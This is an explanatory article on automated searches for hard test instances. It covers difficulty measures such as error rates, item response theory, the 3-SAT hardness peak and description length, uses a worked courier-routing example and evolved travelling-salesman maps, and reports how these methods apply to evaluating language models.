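# Automated search for hard test instances and what it shows about the limits of AI systems

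## What a search for hard test instances is

An automated search for hard test instances evaluates an algorithm or AI model by using a program to look for the problems it handles worst. In the more familiar method, the benchmark, people collect a fixed set of problems, run every system on it and report an average score. A search instead starts from one system. The program tries a problem, measures how badly the system did, and uses the result to choose the next problem. Researchers in optimisation (the study of finding the best routes, schedules and packings) began the practice, and others now apply it to image classifiers and language models.

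### The general form

Most of these searches fit one line:

maximise d(x; M) over all x in X, subject to V(x) = 1

Here x is an *instance*, one concrete problem such as a set of cities to plan a route through, an image to classify or a question to answer. M is the *target*, the algorithm or model whose weaknesses the search looks for. The *difficulty measure* d is a number that rises as the target does worse, such as its error rate or running time. The *validity constraint* V equals 1 if the instance counts as a fair problem and 0 otherwise. X is the space of instances that the search may consider. The formula specifies only the goal of the search, so it doesn't include the *searcher*, the program that proposes, scores and selects instances.

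In "hard for M", M has to stand for an algorithm or model together with its whole set-up, or the phrase has no definite meaning. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, recommend separating an algorithm from an "algorithm instance", which is the algorithm with its settings, budget and restart rule all fixed. The same distinction applies to language models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model, at one level of reasoning effort, on a set of small games that come without instructions. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the surrounding software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

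### Five cities on a road

A courier starts at a depot and must visit four other cities on the same straight road, in any order, without returning. The courier always drives to the closest city not yet visited, and this nearest-neighbour rule is the target of the search.

Positions are in kilometres east of the depot, so the depot is at 0 and a city at −2 is 2 km to the west. Let d be the length of the courier's route divided by the length of the shortest one, so that d = 1 means the rule did as well as possible. On a line, the shortest route goes to the nearer end first, then back across to the other end. X contains every placement of the four cities within 10 km of the depot, and V(x) = 1 if the four cities and the depot are all at least half a kilometre apart. The searcher can be a person working by hand, who moves one city at a time and keeps the move unless d falls.

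| Positions | Courier's route | Its length (km) | Shortest (km) | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, −2 | 8 | 7 | 1.14 |
| −1.1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, −1.1 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 1.37 |
| −1.1, 0, 1, 2, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 5, −1.1 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 1.54 |
| −1.1, 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 3, 5, −1.1 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 1.54 |
| −1.1, 0, 1, 3, 7 | 0, 1, 3, 7, −1.1 | 15.1 | 9.2 | 1.64 |

In the last row, the western city is always slightly farther away than the next city to the east. The distances are 1.1 km and 1 km from the depot, 2.1 km and 2 km from the city at 1 km, and 4.1 km and 4 km from the city at 3 km. The courier therefore visits the western city last, driving 8.1 km back to reach it, and the whole route is 64% longer than the shortest one.

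This is close to the maximum for this pattern. If the western city is m km out and the courier visits it last, the three eastern cities can be at most m, 3m and 7m out, and d can't exceed 15/9, or about 1.67.

Changing any of the four parts, starting with the search procedure, changes the result. In the table, d did not rise from the third row to the fourth. A search that accepted only strict improvements would never have reached the fifth row by moves of one kilometre, because no such move from the third row raises d. For example, moving the last city from 5 to 6 makes the courier turn back at 2, and d drops to 1.49. Evolutionary search varies a whole population of candidates and keeps those that score best. One reason to use it is that it can continue from more than one candidate.

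If d measured wasted kilometres instead of a ratio, the searcher could increase it just by enlarging the map. Moving the farthest city out to 10 km and scaling the rest of the map to match raises the waste from 5.9 km to 8.4 km but leaves the ratio unchanged. A larger search space also helps the searcher. Adding a sixth city raises the upper limit on the ratio for this pattern to 31/17, about 1.82.

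The validity constraint matters most. If the searcher could edit the table of distances directly, without any requirement that the distances come from positions on a road, it could set the trip from the city at 7 to the city at −1.1 at 1,000 km, and d would jump to about 109. That result would be useless, since no such road exists. Test sets have a similar problem with broken items, which a system fails because the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, even though experts had written and vetted them.

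Searches aimed at language models have the same parts at a larger scale. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) looked for topics on which translation systems do badly. Their space held about 3,200 topics, and their difficulty measure was an automatic score of translation quality, with lower scores counted as harder. Their searcher was a bandit algorithm, which divides a fixed budget between trying new options and returning to those that have given the best results so far.

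### Why people search

An average score on a fixed test set reveals little about rare failures. If a model fails on one in 10,000 of the questions people ask it, a random sample of 1,000 of those questions has about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much inconsistency a high average score can hide. The benchmark has 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models get 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. Their chance of getting all four variants in a family right four times each, sixteen answers in total, averages 85.8%.

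It is worth comparing that figure with what pure bad luck would produce. If each answer independently had a 3% chance of being wrong, sixteen correct answers in a row would happen about 61% of the time. The measured figure is well above this, so the errors must bunch up on particular prompts. Bunched errors are what a searcher needs, because finding one failure is then a clue to where others are. (The percentages do describe a filtered set: Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate prompt only if at least one model on their panel had failed it at least once in four tries.)

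Random sampling is a poor substitute for a search because so many random instances are easy. On the courier's road, if each of the four cities is equally likely to fall east or west of the depot, one map in eight has all four on the same side, where the nearest-neighbour rule can't go wrong. Xu and colleagues compared their search with uniform random sampling of topics, scoring each method by the average difficulty of the ten hardest topics it found, on a scale from 0 to 100. For $104, random sampling reached 16.3 and the search 19.7. For $10,403, a hundred times as much, random sampling reached only 18.2 and the search 31.8, though they simulated the results beyond the budget they actually spent.

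*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the top-performing models because their scores are all so high or so similar. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a recent example. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its problems, typically after some weeks of research on each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5%, and that Epoch AI's website had once suggested some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the new model. By then, AI systems had collectively solved every problem in Tier 4 at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

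Scores on ARC-AGI-3 approached the maximum even faster. ARC Prize announced the benchmark on 25 March (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), and R&D World reported that the best of the frontier models first tested scored 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with the more generous of the two set-ups.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't seem to prevent saturation. Across 60 benchmarks, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that private test sets had limited impact on it, while a benchmark's age and scale predicted it strongly. Writing harder questions by hand works for a while, but then people have to do it again. A search is attractive because it can be rerun against each new model with some computation.

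### Hooker's case against inherited test sets

People were dissatisfied with fixed test sets long before language models existed. J. N. Hooker, an operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized them sharply in *Testing Heuristics* (1995). At the time, researchers usually tested a new algorithm against older ones on a standard set of problems and published if the new one won. Hooker compared this to a track meet. A race shows which algorithm is faster but not why, since the competing programs differ in dozens of ways at once, including how much effort went into tuning them.

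The problems in the standard sets were also suspect. A test problem usually enters the literature in a paper that introduces an algorithm, and the paper would probably not have been published unless the algorithm did well on the problem. Problems that existing methods can solve are therefore more likely to become standard. A new algorithm with different strengths then does poorly on them and goes unpublished, so that, in Hooker's phrase, "problems begin to design algorithms", even if no one cheats.

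Random generation didn't solve the problem. Hooker's example was satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a list of logical formulas makes all the formulas true. Random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value. Practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty, apparently because the structures that matter in practice almost never arise by chance. A random sample, however large, may therefore not contain them.

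Hooker's remedy was to run controlled experiments on problems made deliberately atypical to isolate one characteristic at a time. The courier example is small enough to try this on, keeping the eastern cities at 1, 3 and 7 km and moving only the western one. When the western city is 0.9 km out, the courier goes there first and d is exactly 1. At 1.1 km, d jumps to 1.64, then falls to 1.45 at 2 km, 1.20 at 4 km and 1 at 7 km. So d is highest when the western city is slightly farther away than the nearest eastern one, and it falls as the western city moves farther out.

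A search alone would have found the bad map but not this explanation. Search addresses half of Hooker's complaint, because researchers no longer have to take their test problems from earlier papers. To address the other half, they have to vary the *features* of the instances (their measurable properties, such as how clustered the cities are) and measure how d changes. Instance spaces, which are maps of instances arranged by their features, grew out of that need.

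Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues repeat the worry that competitions encourage overfitting to the test problems, but they also say that competitions motivate people to develop new algorithms.

### Worst case, average case and ranking

The formula at the start of this section describes a *worst case*, the largest value of d over all valid instances. An *average case* is the expected value of d when instances come from some probability distribution D. The two can differ greatly. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes time proportional to n² on the worst ordering of n items and to n log n on average. If the courier's cities all lie to the east on 364 days of the year, and the bad map comes up on the remaining day, then d averages 1.002 and has a worst value of 1.64. Which figure matters depends on how serious the consequences of a bad day are.

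*Needed* (Hooker, 1993) criticized both worst-case and average-case analysis as mathematicians used them, because worst cases seldom occur and average-case theorems assume a distribution of random problems that is typically nothing like reality. The first objection applies fully to a search for hard instances. The search shows that a bad instance exists, but without a distribution D it doesn't show how often such instances occur in practice.

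Any valid instance that a search finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad. If the search finds nothing, the target may be sound, or the searcher may have stopped too early, as the strict pencil searcher did in the third row of the table. For one pattern on the courier's road, a short proof gives an upper bound that matches the worst case found, but there is normally no such proof for a language model answering open questions. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues pass on the advice to limit claims about an algorithm to the instances tested. This is especially important when a program picked those instances because the algorithm did badly on them.

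Such instances are also unsuitable for ranking systems. Suppose a second courier always serves the east first and then the west. On the mirror image of the bad map (1.1, 0, −1, −3, −7), the east-first courier drives the shortest route, 9.2 km, and the nearest-neighbour courier drives 15.1 km. On the map −0.9, 0, 1, 3, 7, the nearest-neighbour courier drives the shortest route, 8.8 km, and the east-first courier drives 14.9 km. A search aimed at either courier can therefore make the other look better. A fair ranking requires instances chosen without regard to which systems fail them. Some of those instances must also separate the systems, because a problem that all of them solve or all of them fail doesn't change their order.

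A test near the limit of present ability can fail to rank systems for that last reason. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected as significant and difficult. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. Four other models solved none, so the test can't rank those four against each other. The limit it found for Astra also depends on the budget, which was $300 per problem. In additional attempts, many with more money and different set-ups, Astra brought its total to five.

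## How difficulty is measured

The instances a search finds depend largely on the difficulty measure d. A search for slow cases and a search for wrong answers can cover the same space and find no instances in common. Most measures require running the target or a pool of models on the instance. A few use only the instance itself. These would be the most useful if they worked, because they could rate a problem that no system has solved yet.

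### Running the target

For an algorithm that always reaches the right answer in the end, the natural measure is how long it takes:

d(x; M) = time that M needs on x

Running time in seconds depends on the computer, so researchers often count operations instead. Many programs for satisfiability problems guess a value for one variable, follow the consequences and back up when they meet a contradiction. A common count for these programs is the number of leaves in the search tree, which are the points where a line of guesses ended. By either measure, the simplest way to get a high score is to make the instance bigger, so a search for instances that take long to solve has to fix their size.

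Optimisation algorithms usually finish on time with an answer that is merely worse than it could be. The measure for them is the one from the courier example, cost relative to the optimum:

d(x; M) = cost of M's solution / cost of the best solution

The denominator requires the best solution, which may be unknown for a large routing problem. If the evaluator substitutes the best solution found so far, d is too low whenever a better one exists. If the evaluator substitutes a lower bound that no solution can beat, d is too high, and the searcher drifts towards instances where the bound is loose, even if those instances aren't hard for the target.

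Comparing the target with a second solver B avoids the need for an optimum:

d(x; M, B) = cost of M's solution − cost of B's solution

This measure favours instances on which B does well and M does badly, which is what someone choosing between two algorithms wants to see. It does not detect weaknesses that the two share. On the courier's bad map, for example, the nearest-neighbour courier and the east-first courier take the same overlong route, so the gap is zero.

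Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an evaluator asks n times, counts the k correct answers and uses the error rate:

d(x; M) = 1 − k/n

A search that asks each question only a few times will tend to keep some questions that the model got wrong by chance. Suppose a searcher tries 1,000 questions, asks each one five times, and the model has a 30% chance of error each time. The probability of five wrong answers in a row is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so on average about two questions will score 1.0 for difficulty. Asking them again with fresh samples will usually show that their true error rate is lower. Repetition won't identify a question with a wrong answer key, which can score 1.0 every time.

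*Semantic entropy* needs no answer key. The evaluator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H(x) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

where p_c is the share of the answers in group c. Ten answers that agree give 0 bits, and an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit. The measure picks out questions on which the model is unsure, and these are often questions that it gets wrong. But a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0, so the searcher passes over its most confident mistakes. And if the question is to name any prime number, ten different correct answers score 3.3 bits.

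### Running a pool of models

To find items that are hard for models in general, an evaluator can run K models on each item x and combine their error rates e₁(x), …, e_K(x). The evaluator can take the average, (1/K) Σ e_k(x), or the minimum, min e_k(x), which is high only if every model has a high error rate on the item. AutoBencher, which uses a language model to search for hard topics, includes the minimum in its objective.

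Two items and five models are enough to make these measures disagree.

| Item | Pass rates of the five models | Average error | Lowest error | Fifth model's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

A search that ranks instances by average error would score A and B about the same. One that ranks them by the lowest error of any model would return B, and one that targets the fifth model would return A. All three results are valid, since A exposes a weakness in one model and B is moderately hard for all of them.

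The average also depends on which models are in the pool. If a sixth model is added that always fails A and passes B 70% of the time, A's average rises to 0.40 while B's stays at 0.30. The lowest error for A and B doesn't change, but a wrong answer key tends to make every model fail and so produces a nearly ideal score on that measure.

Item response theory, which comes from the study of educational tests, estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together, from a table of who got what right. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use its two-parameter form:

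P(model i answers item j correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the ability of model i and b_j is the difficulty of item j, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes it half the time. The discrimination a_j sets how quickly the chance of passing rises with ability. A model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time if a_j = 1 and 95% of the time if a_j = 3. Fixing a_j at 1 for all items gives the one-parameter, or Rasch, model.

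Unlike an average, this method takes into account which models fail an item. If strong models fail it and weak ones pass it, no positive value of the discrimination parameter *a* fits well, and the estimate of *a* is low. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination were mislabelled.

Maximising the difficulty b can still give strange results. All five models have a success rate of 0.7 on item B in the table. If the models differ in ability, the item's curve must be almost flat, so a is close to zero, and the curve would drop to one half only at an ability far below that of any of the models. With a = 0.1, b is about −8.5. Item response theory would therefore rate B as extremely easy, although every model fails it three times in ten.

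If every model fails an item, its difficulty b has no finite best estimate without some prior assumption. The item also provides little information about ability. An item's statistical information about a model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer, so it is greatest when P is one half. Hofmann and colleagues choose the questions with the most information. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, their method measured models in training more accurately than random sampling did, with a fiftieth of the questions. A search that only raises b moves away from the questions they would choose.

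Part of the trouble is that the two-parameter formula assumes a sufficiently able model will always succeed. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a four-parameter version. Writing g for the guessing rate and f for what they call feasibility, it is

P = g + (f − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

so that g is the chance of success without understanding and f is the highest chance that even an excellent model has. A broken item can then show up as a low f instead of a high b. The price is more to estimate. Zhou and colleagues fitted 41,871 items from the results of 12 models, which leaves a dozen passes and failures per item to determine four numbers, and I would not lean on the values for any single item.

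### Whether one number per item is enough

In the one- and two-parameter models, a more able model has a better chance than a less able one on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, drop that assumption. They analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, with the formula

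log-odds of a correct answer = θ_m + β_i − ‖z_m − w_i‖

The first two terms are the Rasch model again, with β_i as the easiness of item i. The new last term subtracts the distance between model m and item i, which have positions z_m and w_i on a shared two-dimensional map, so a model does better on nearby items than its overall ability would suggest. The fit estimates these positions only from which models passed which items.

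The study compares a small model from the Phi family with a larger one from DeepSeek. They answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly, but on 2,158 items exactly one of them was right. This count is limited evidence that the models differ in which items they can answer, because two models that each independently got a random 56% of the items right would disagree on about 2,830.

The types of questions on which the models disagree provide better evidence. The Phi model got 92.0% of the questions on adjective order right and the DeepSeek model 56.0%, but on geometric shapes Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%. Giving each model a single ability score and each item a single difficulty score cannot account for this reversal.

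An even clearer example is Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no answers. The model BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The average error of the two models is therefore 0.5 on every item, although each model's own error is always 0 or 1.

This last example also shows that much of the pattern has little to do with reasoning. Luo and colleagues measured how consistently neighbouring items on the map shared a correct answer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For yes-or-no items the figure was 0.96, but it fell to 0.11 when they adjusted separately for each model and each correct answer within each task. A search aimed at BgGPT could fill a benchmark with "hard" items just by choosing questions whose answer is "no".

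Some differences between models remained after that adjustment. In a separate test on 100 models, adding the map to the task and answer adjustments reduced the average prediction error (log loss) on held-out results from 0.354 to 0.332, and the error fell in all ten overlapping splits. So one number per item is not enough to predict which items a given model will fail, though the gain from the map is modest once answer effects are accounted for.

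One dimension of ability per benchmark may be enough for tracking a model's overall standing. Hofmann and colleagues, who had that goal, got worse results when they tried item response models with several dimensions. But the interaction between model and item matters when searching for items that a particular target model fails.

### The hardness peak in random 3-SAT

All the measures so far need somebody to attempt the instance. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor argued that a large class of computing problems have a parameter that can be read from the instance without attempting it, and that the hard instances occur at a critical value of this parameter.

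The best-studied example is random 3-SAT, a form of the satisfiability problem from Hooker's example. A formula has n variables and m clauses of three terms each, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", which must all be true together. The parameter is the clause-to-variable ratio:

α = m/n

Each clause in a random 3-SAT formula rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^m solutions on average. With 20 variables, that is about 350 solutions for 60 clauses, 5.5 for 91 and 0.1 for 120. A solver quickly finds a solution when there are few clauses, and early contradictions rule out most of the search tree when there are many. According to Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, the hard formulas lie in between, with few solutions but many partial solutions, so a solver searches deep into the tree before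 reaching a contradiction.

Crawford and Auton built their clauses as Mitchell, Selman and Levesque had done in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability one half. They then looked for the point at which half of the formulas are satisfiable, since the peak in difficulty lies very near it. With 20 variables it came at 91 clauses, a ratio of 4.55, and with 200 variables at 854 clauses, a ratio of 4.27. Their fitted formula for n variables,

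m = 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3)

puts it at about 4.26 for large n. This value rests on experiments and on calculations borrowed from physics. Mathematicians have proved that a sharp threshold exists when the clauses are long enough, as *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) recounts.

A searcher could use closeness to the peak as its difficulty measure without running a solver, but it would miss exceptionally hard formulas far from the peak, because α describes how *typical* formulas behave. Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The satisfiability constraint gap*, tested 100,000 formulas of 100 variables at each of many ratios, using a related method in which clauses vary in length. The median number of leaves in the search tree peaked at 9, at a ratio of 3.9, where the hardest formula produced 10,959 leaves. At a ratio of 2.9, where most formulas are satisfiable and usually easy,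 the hardest produced 185,902.

Crawford and Auton found no such exceptionally hard formulas below the peak in random 3-SAT. The hardest formulas they found there were many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable ones near the peak. They used a different solver and a different method of generating formulas, so the location of the hardest cases depends on more than the ratio of clauses to variables. They also warn that the 4.26 figure applies only to this method of generating formulas. A scheduling problem translated into clauses will probably have a crossover point too, but at a ratio that bears little or no relation to 4.26.

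### Language models across the peak

If formulas at the peak are inherently hard for any reasoner, language models should do worse on them too. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) reported in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* that they do. They rewrote about 5,000 formulas as puzzles about ordering from a menu and asked five models to find a solution or report that none existed. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, did well on both sides of the peak, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones.

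These formulas had at most ten variables, and so at most 1,024 assignments to check. At that size, the difference between easy and hard formulas is negligible for any solver. The share of all assignments that were solutions did predict the weaker models' success. This is consistent with those models making plausible guesses, which are more likely to be right when there are more solutions.

The peak disappeared with larger formulas. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, generated 320 formulas of 75 variables at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. A conventional solver's effort peaked near 4.26, as expected. Most of the 12 language models answered "satisfiable" at every ratio. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at 3.5, where nearly every formula is satisfiable, and close to zero from 5.0 upwards, where almost none are. Only GPT-5's answers roughly followed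 the true proportion of satisfiable formulas, though they changed late and gradually as the ratio rose.

Error rate here mostly reflects the share of formulas that are satisfiable. To remove that effect, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable version made by a small edit, such as negating one literal or deleting a clause. A model gets credit only if it judges both versions correctly, so always answering "satisfiable" scores 0 instead of 50%. GPT-5 scored 79% on pairs with 25 variables and 35% on pairs with 50, though most of its runs at 50 timed out.

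In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) separated the ratio from the work a solver has to do, which rise together in random formulas. Verma used two kinds of graph to build pairs of unsatisfiable formula families with nearly the same ratio, about 2.67. In the largest formulas, a solver hit 51 times as many conflicts (dead ends that force it to back up) in one family as in the other. Three language models then judged formulas from both families that were small enough for the models' accuracy to be measured.

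If solver effort predicted difficulty for the models, all three should have done better on the family with short proofs. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. The pooled difference across the three models was 1.7 points, indistinguishable from zero. The ratio of clauses to variables predicted difficulty no better. Random formulas with a ratio of 6 were the easiest unsatisfiable family for the solver, but the models judged at most 27% of them correctly.

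Surface form mattered much more, at least for one model. Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in five formulas that Llama 3.3 had judged correctly every time. These edits didn't change the logic or the length of the shortest proof, but the model's accuracy fell to 6.7%.

Even problems that conventional programs solve quickly at any size can be hard for language models. One example is 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied when each clause has at most two variables. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) used chains of implications to build unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS recognized 91.7% of the formulas with five clauses as unsatisfiable, and 40.0% of those with a hundred.

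All four studies tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, and stronger models may well get further before they fail. The more lasting lesson is that the ratio indicates how hard random formulas are for backtracking solvers, while a search for formulas that are hard for a language model can usefully vary the ratio but has no good reason to maximise it.

### Description length in bits

A more general idea is to measure how much one would have to be told to solve the problem. The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, asks for the next letter in a sequence and rates each sequence by the shortest program that generates it. The theory behind it uses a quantity due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

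Kt(x) = min over programs p that output x of [length of p in bits + log₂(running time of p)]

The logarithm comes from the time a blind search takes. Trying all programs up to length ℓ takes about 2^ℓ attempts, each running for time τ, so the total time is about 2^ℓ × τ. The base-2 logarithm of this is ℓ + log₂ τ, and each extra bit doubles the total time.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces the programs with hints in plain English and the computer with a language model, the *reference machine*. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. A hint such as "chemical elements" gives it away, since these are the first letters of the elements' symbols. The difficulty of continuing a visible part t with the right terms s is

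Kt(s | t) = min over hints p that work of [−Σ log₂ P(token of p | t and the tokens before it) + log₂ τ]

where P is the probability that the reference machine gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the hint, and τ is the number of tokens it then processes and generates. Say a working hint has three tokens, with probabilities 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32. They cost 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 bits. If the machine uses 1,024 tokens to reach the answer, that adds 10 bits, and the item is rated at 21 unless a cheaper hint turns up.

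Any finite sequence has many possible continuations, so a sequence passes the C-test only if no rival rule of similar length gives a different continuation. The sequence a, b, b, c, c fails because "the nth letter n times" continues with c, while "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d. Of 151 generated sequences, 107 ran consistently, 71 also had no such rival, and 51 had an answer that the reference machine, the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, could reach from some hint.

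Twelve models tried those 51 items. Difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success overall, and −0.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of them. That is impressive for a rating produced by a much weaker model. Some of the correlation comes from length, though, because the number of bits needed to encode the visible part alone had a correlation of −0.68 with success. Complicated rules need more terms to identify them, so hard items also tend to be long.

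The difficulty in bits also depends on the reference machine. Qwen3-8B, a smaller related model, could certify only 32 items, and it gave many of them a higher difficulty because hints that worked for the larger model didn't work for it. Nobody can check every possible hint, so the published figure is an upper limit. A search that maximised it would tend to select sequences for which a short hint exists but was not found.

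### Human time and rated demands

People are another possible yardstick. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a professional, and summarises each AI system by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's original formula for system j on a task of length t is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_j − β_j log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, α_j reflects the system's overall ability, and β_j is how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

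Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f(log₂ t), constrained only never to decrease, and fitted it to the data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Moving a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

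Human time was still a good guide to difficulty on these tasks, and the revised curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line. The times are less reliable than they look, because METR averages only the successful attempts, typically out of about four per task, and uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks with no usable measurement. Human time has a more basic drawback for a searcher that goes through thousands of candidates, because people have to do the tasks to measure it.

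Ratings take fewer resources to obtain. A human or machine rater reads the item and scores how much it demands of various abilities, using a written rubric for each. Zhou and colleagues cite ADeLe, a system that builds capability profiles of AI models from such rubrics. The result is a list of levels, r(x) = (r₁, …, r_K), which a searcher must reduce to one number to maximise. An item rated 5 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning counts as harder than one rated 3 for each if the searcher takes the highest level, but as easier if the searcher adds the levels. If the rater is a language model, the search can also overfit to it and produce questions that sound demanding but are easy to answer.

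## Evolving hard instances for optimisation algorithms

The courier example had only four cities to move, so a person could search for a hard layout by hand. A map of a hundred cities requires a program, and since the early 2000s researchers have often used evolutionary algorithms for this search. In *Evolving Binary Constraint Satisfaction Problem Instances that are Difficult to Solve*, Van Hemert (2003) evolved hard instances of a problem in which a solver must give each variable a value without creating any forbidden pair. In *Evolving combinatorial problem instances that are difficult to solve*, Van Hemert (2006) extended the method to satisfiability and routing, and obtained instances harder than those in popular benchmarks.

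### One evolutionary run

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In *Property analysis of symmetric travelling salesman problem instances acquired through evolution* (2005), van Hemert evolved maps of cities to be hard for two programs for solving this problem.

Each map is a list of 100 points (x, y) on a 400 × 400 grid. A run starts with 30 random maps. The searcher gives each map to the target and measures its difficulty by how much work the target does before it stops with a good tour.

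The searcher then makes 29 new maps. For each one, it draws two maps at random from the population and keeps the harder one as a parent, and it picks a second parent the same way. The child takes each city from the same place in one parent's list or the other's. With three cities instead of 100, the parents might be

(10, 10), (200, 50), (390, 300) and (15, 380), (210, 60), (20, 20)

and a child that takes its middle city from the second parent is (10, 10), (210, 60), (390, 300). Mutation then replaces each city, with probability p, by a random point on the grid. The 29 children and the hardest map from the old population make up the next generation. The cycle repeats for 600 generations.

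The mutation rate falls as the run goes on. In generation g it is

p = 0.01 + 0.49 × 2^(−g/2)

which replaces half of the cities at the start, two or three out of 100 by generation 10, and about one from generation 20 onwards. The run therefore explores widely for a short time and spends more than 95% of its generations on small changes.

Both targets are based on the Lin-Kernighan heuristic, which starts from a complete tour and shortens it by exchanging some of its links for others. These exchanges take more than 98% of the running time, so van Hemert used their number as the measure of work. *Chained Lin-Kernighan* repeatedly makes a small change to the finished tour and runs the heuristic again from there. *Lin-Kernighan with cluster compensation* is meant to save work on maps whose cities form clusters. For each pair of cities, it finds the path between them whose longest hop is shortest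 and records the length of that hop. On the courier's bad map (−1.1, 0, 1, 3, 7), the figure for the two end cities is 4 km, the hop from 3 to 7, although they lie 8.1 km apart. This variant uses these figures to skip exchanges that would have to cross a wide gap.

Van Hemert ran 190 separate evolutionary searches against each variant and kept only the hardest map from each search. This took 29 × 600 × 190 = 3,306,000 runs of each variant, one per new map. An unlucky random seed could therefore inflate a map's score, and because the hardest map survived without being retested, the inflated score would persist until another map beat it. This matters most for the cluster-compensating variant, whose effort varies widely.

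### What the evolved maps looked like

Running each variant on the maps evolved to be hard for the other shows how much of the difficulty carried over. The figures are average numbers of exchanges.

| Maps | Chained Lin-Kernighan | With cluster compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 130,539 | 19,660 |
| Evolved against Chained Lin-Kernighan | 1,753,790 | 207,822 |
| Evolved against cluster compensation | 268,544 | 1,934,790 |

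Evolving the maps increased the work of Chained Lin-Kernighan 13-fold and that of the variant with cluster compensation 98-fold. Each set of maps was much easier for the variant it was not evolved against, but still harder than random maps, which van Hemert takes as a sign that the two variants share some sources of difficulty. The maps evolved against cluster compensation only doubled the work of Chained Lin-Kernighan, while those evolved against Chained Lin-Kernighan increased the work of cluster compensation more than tenfold.

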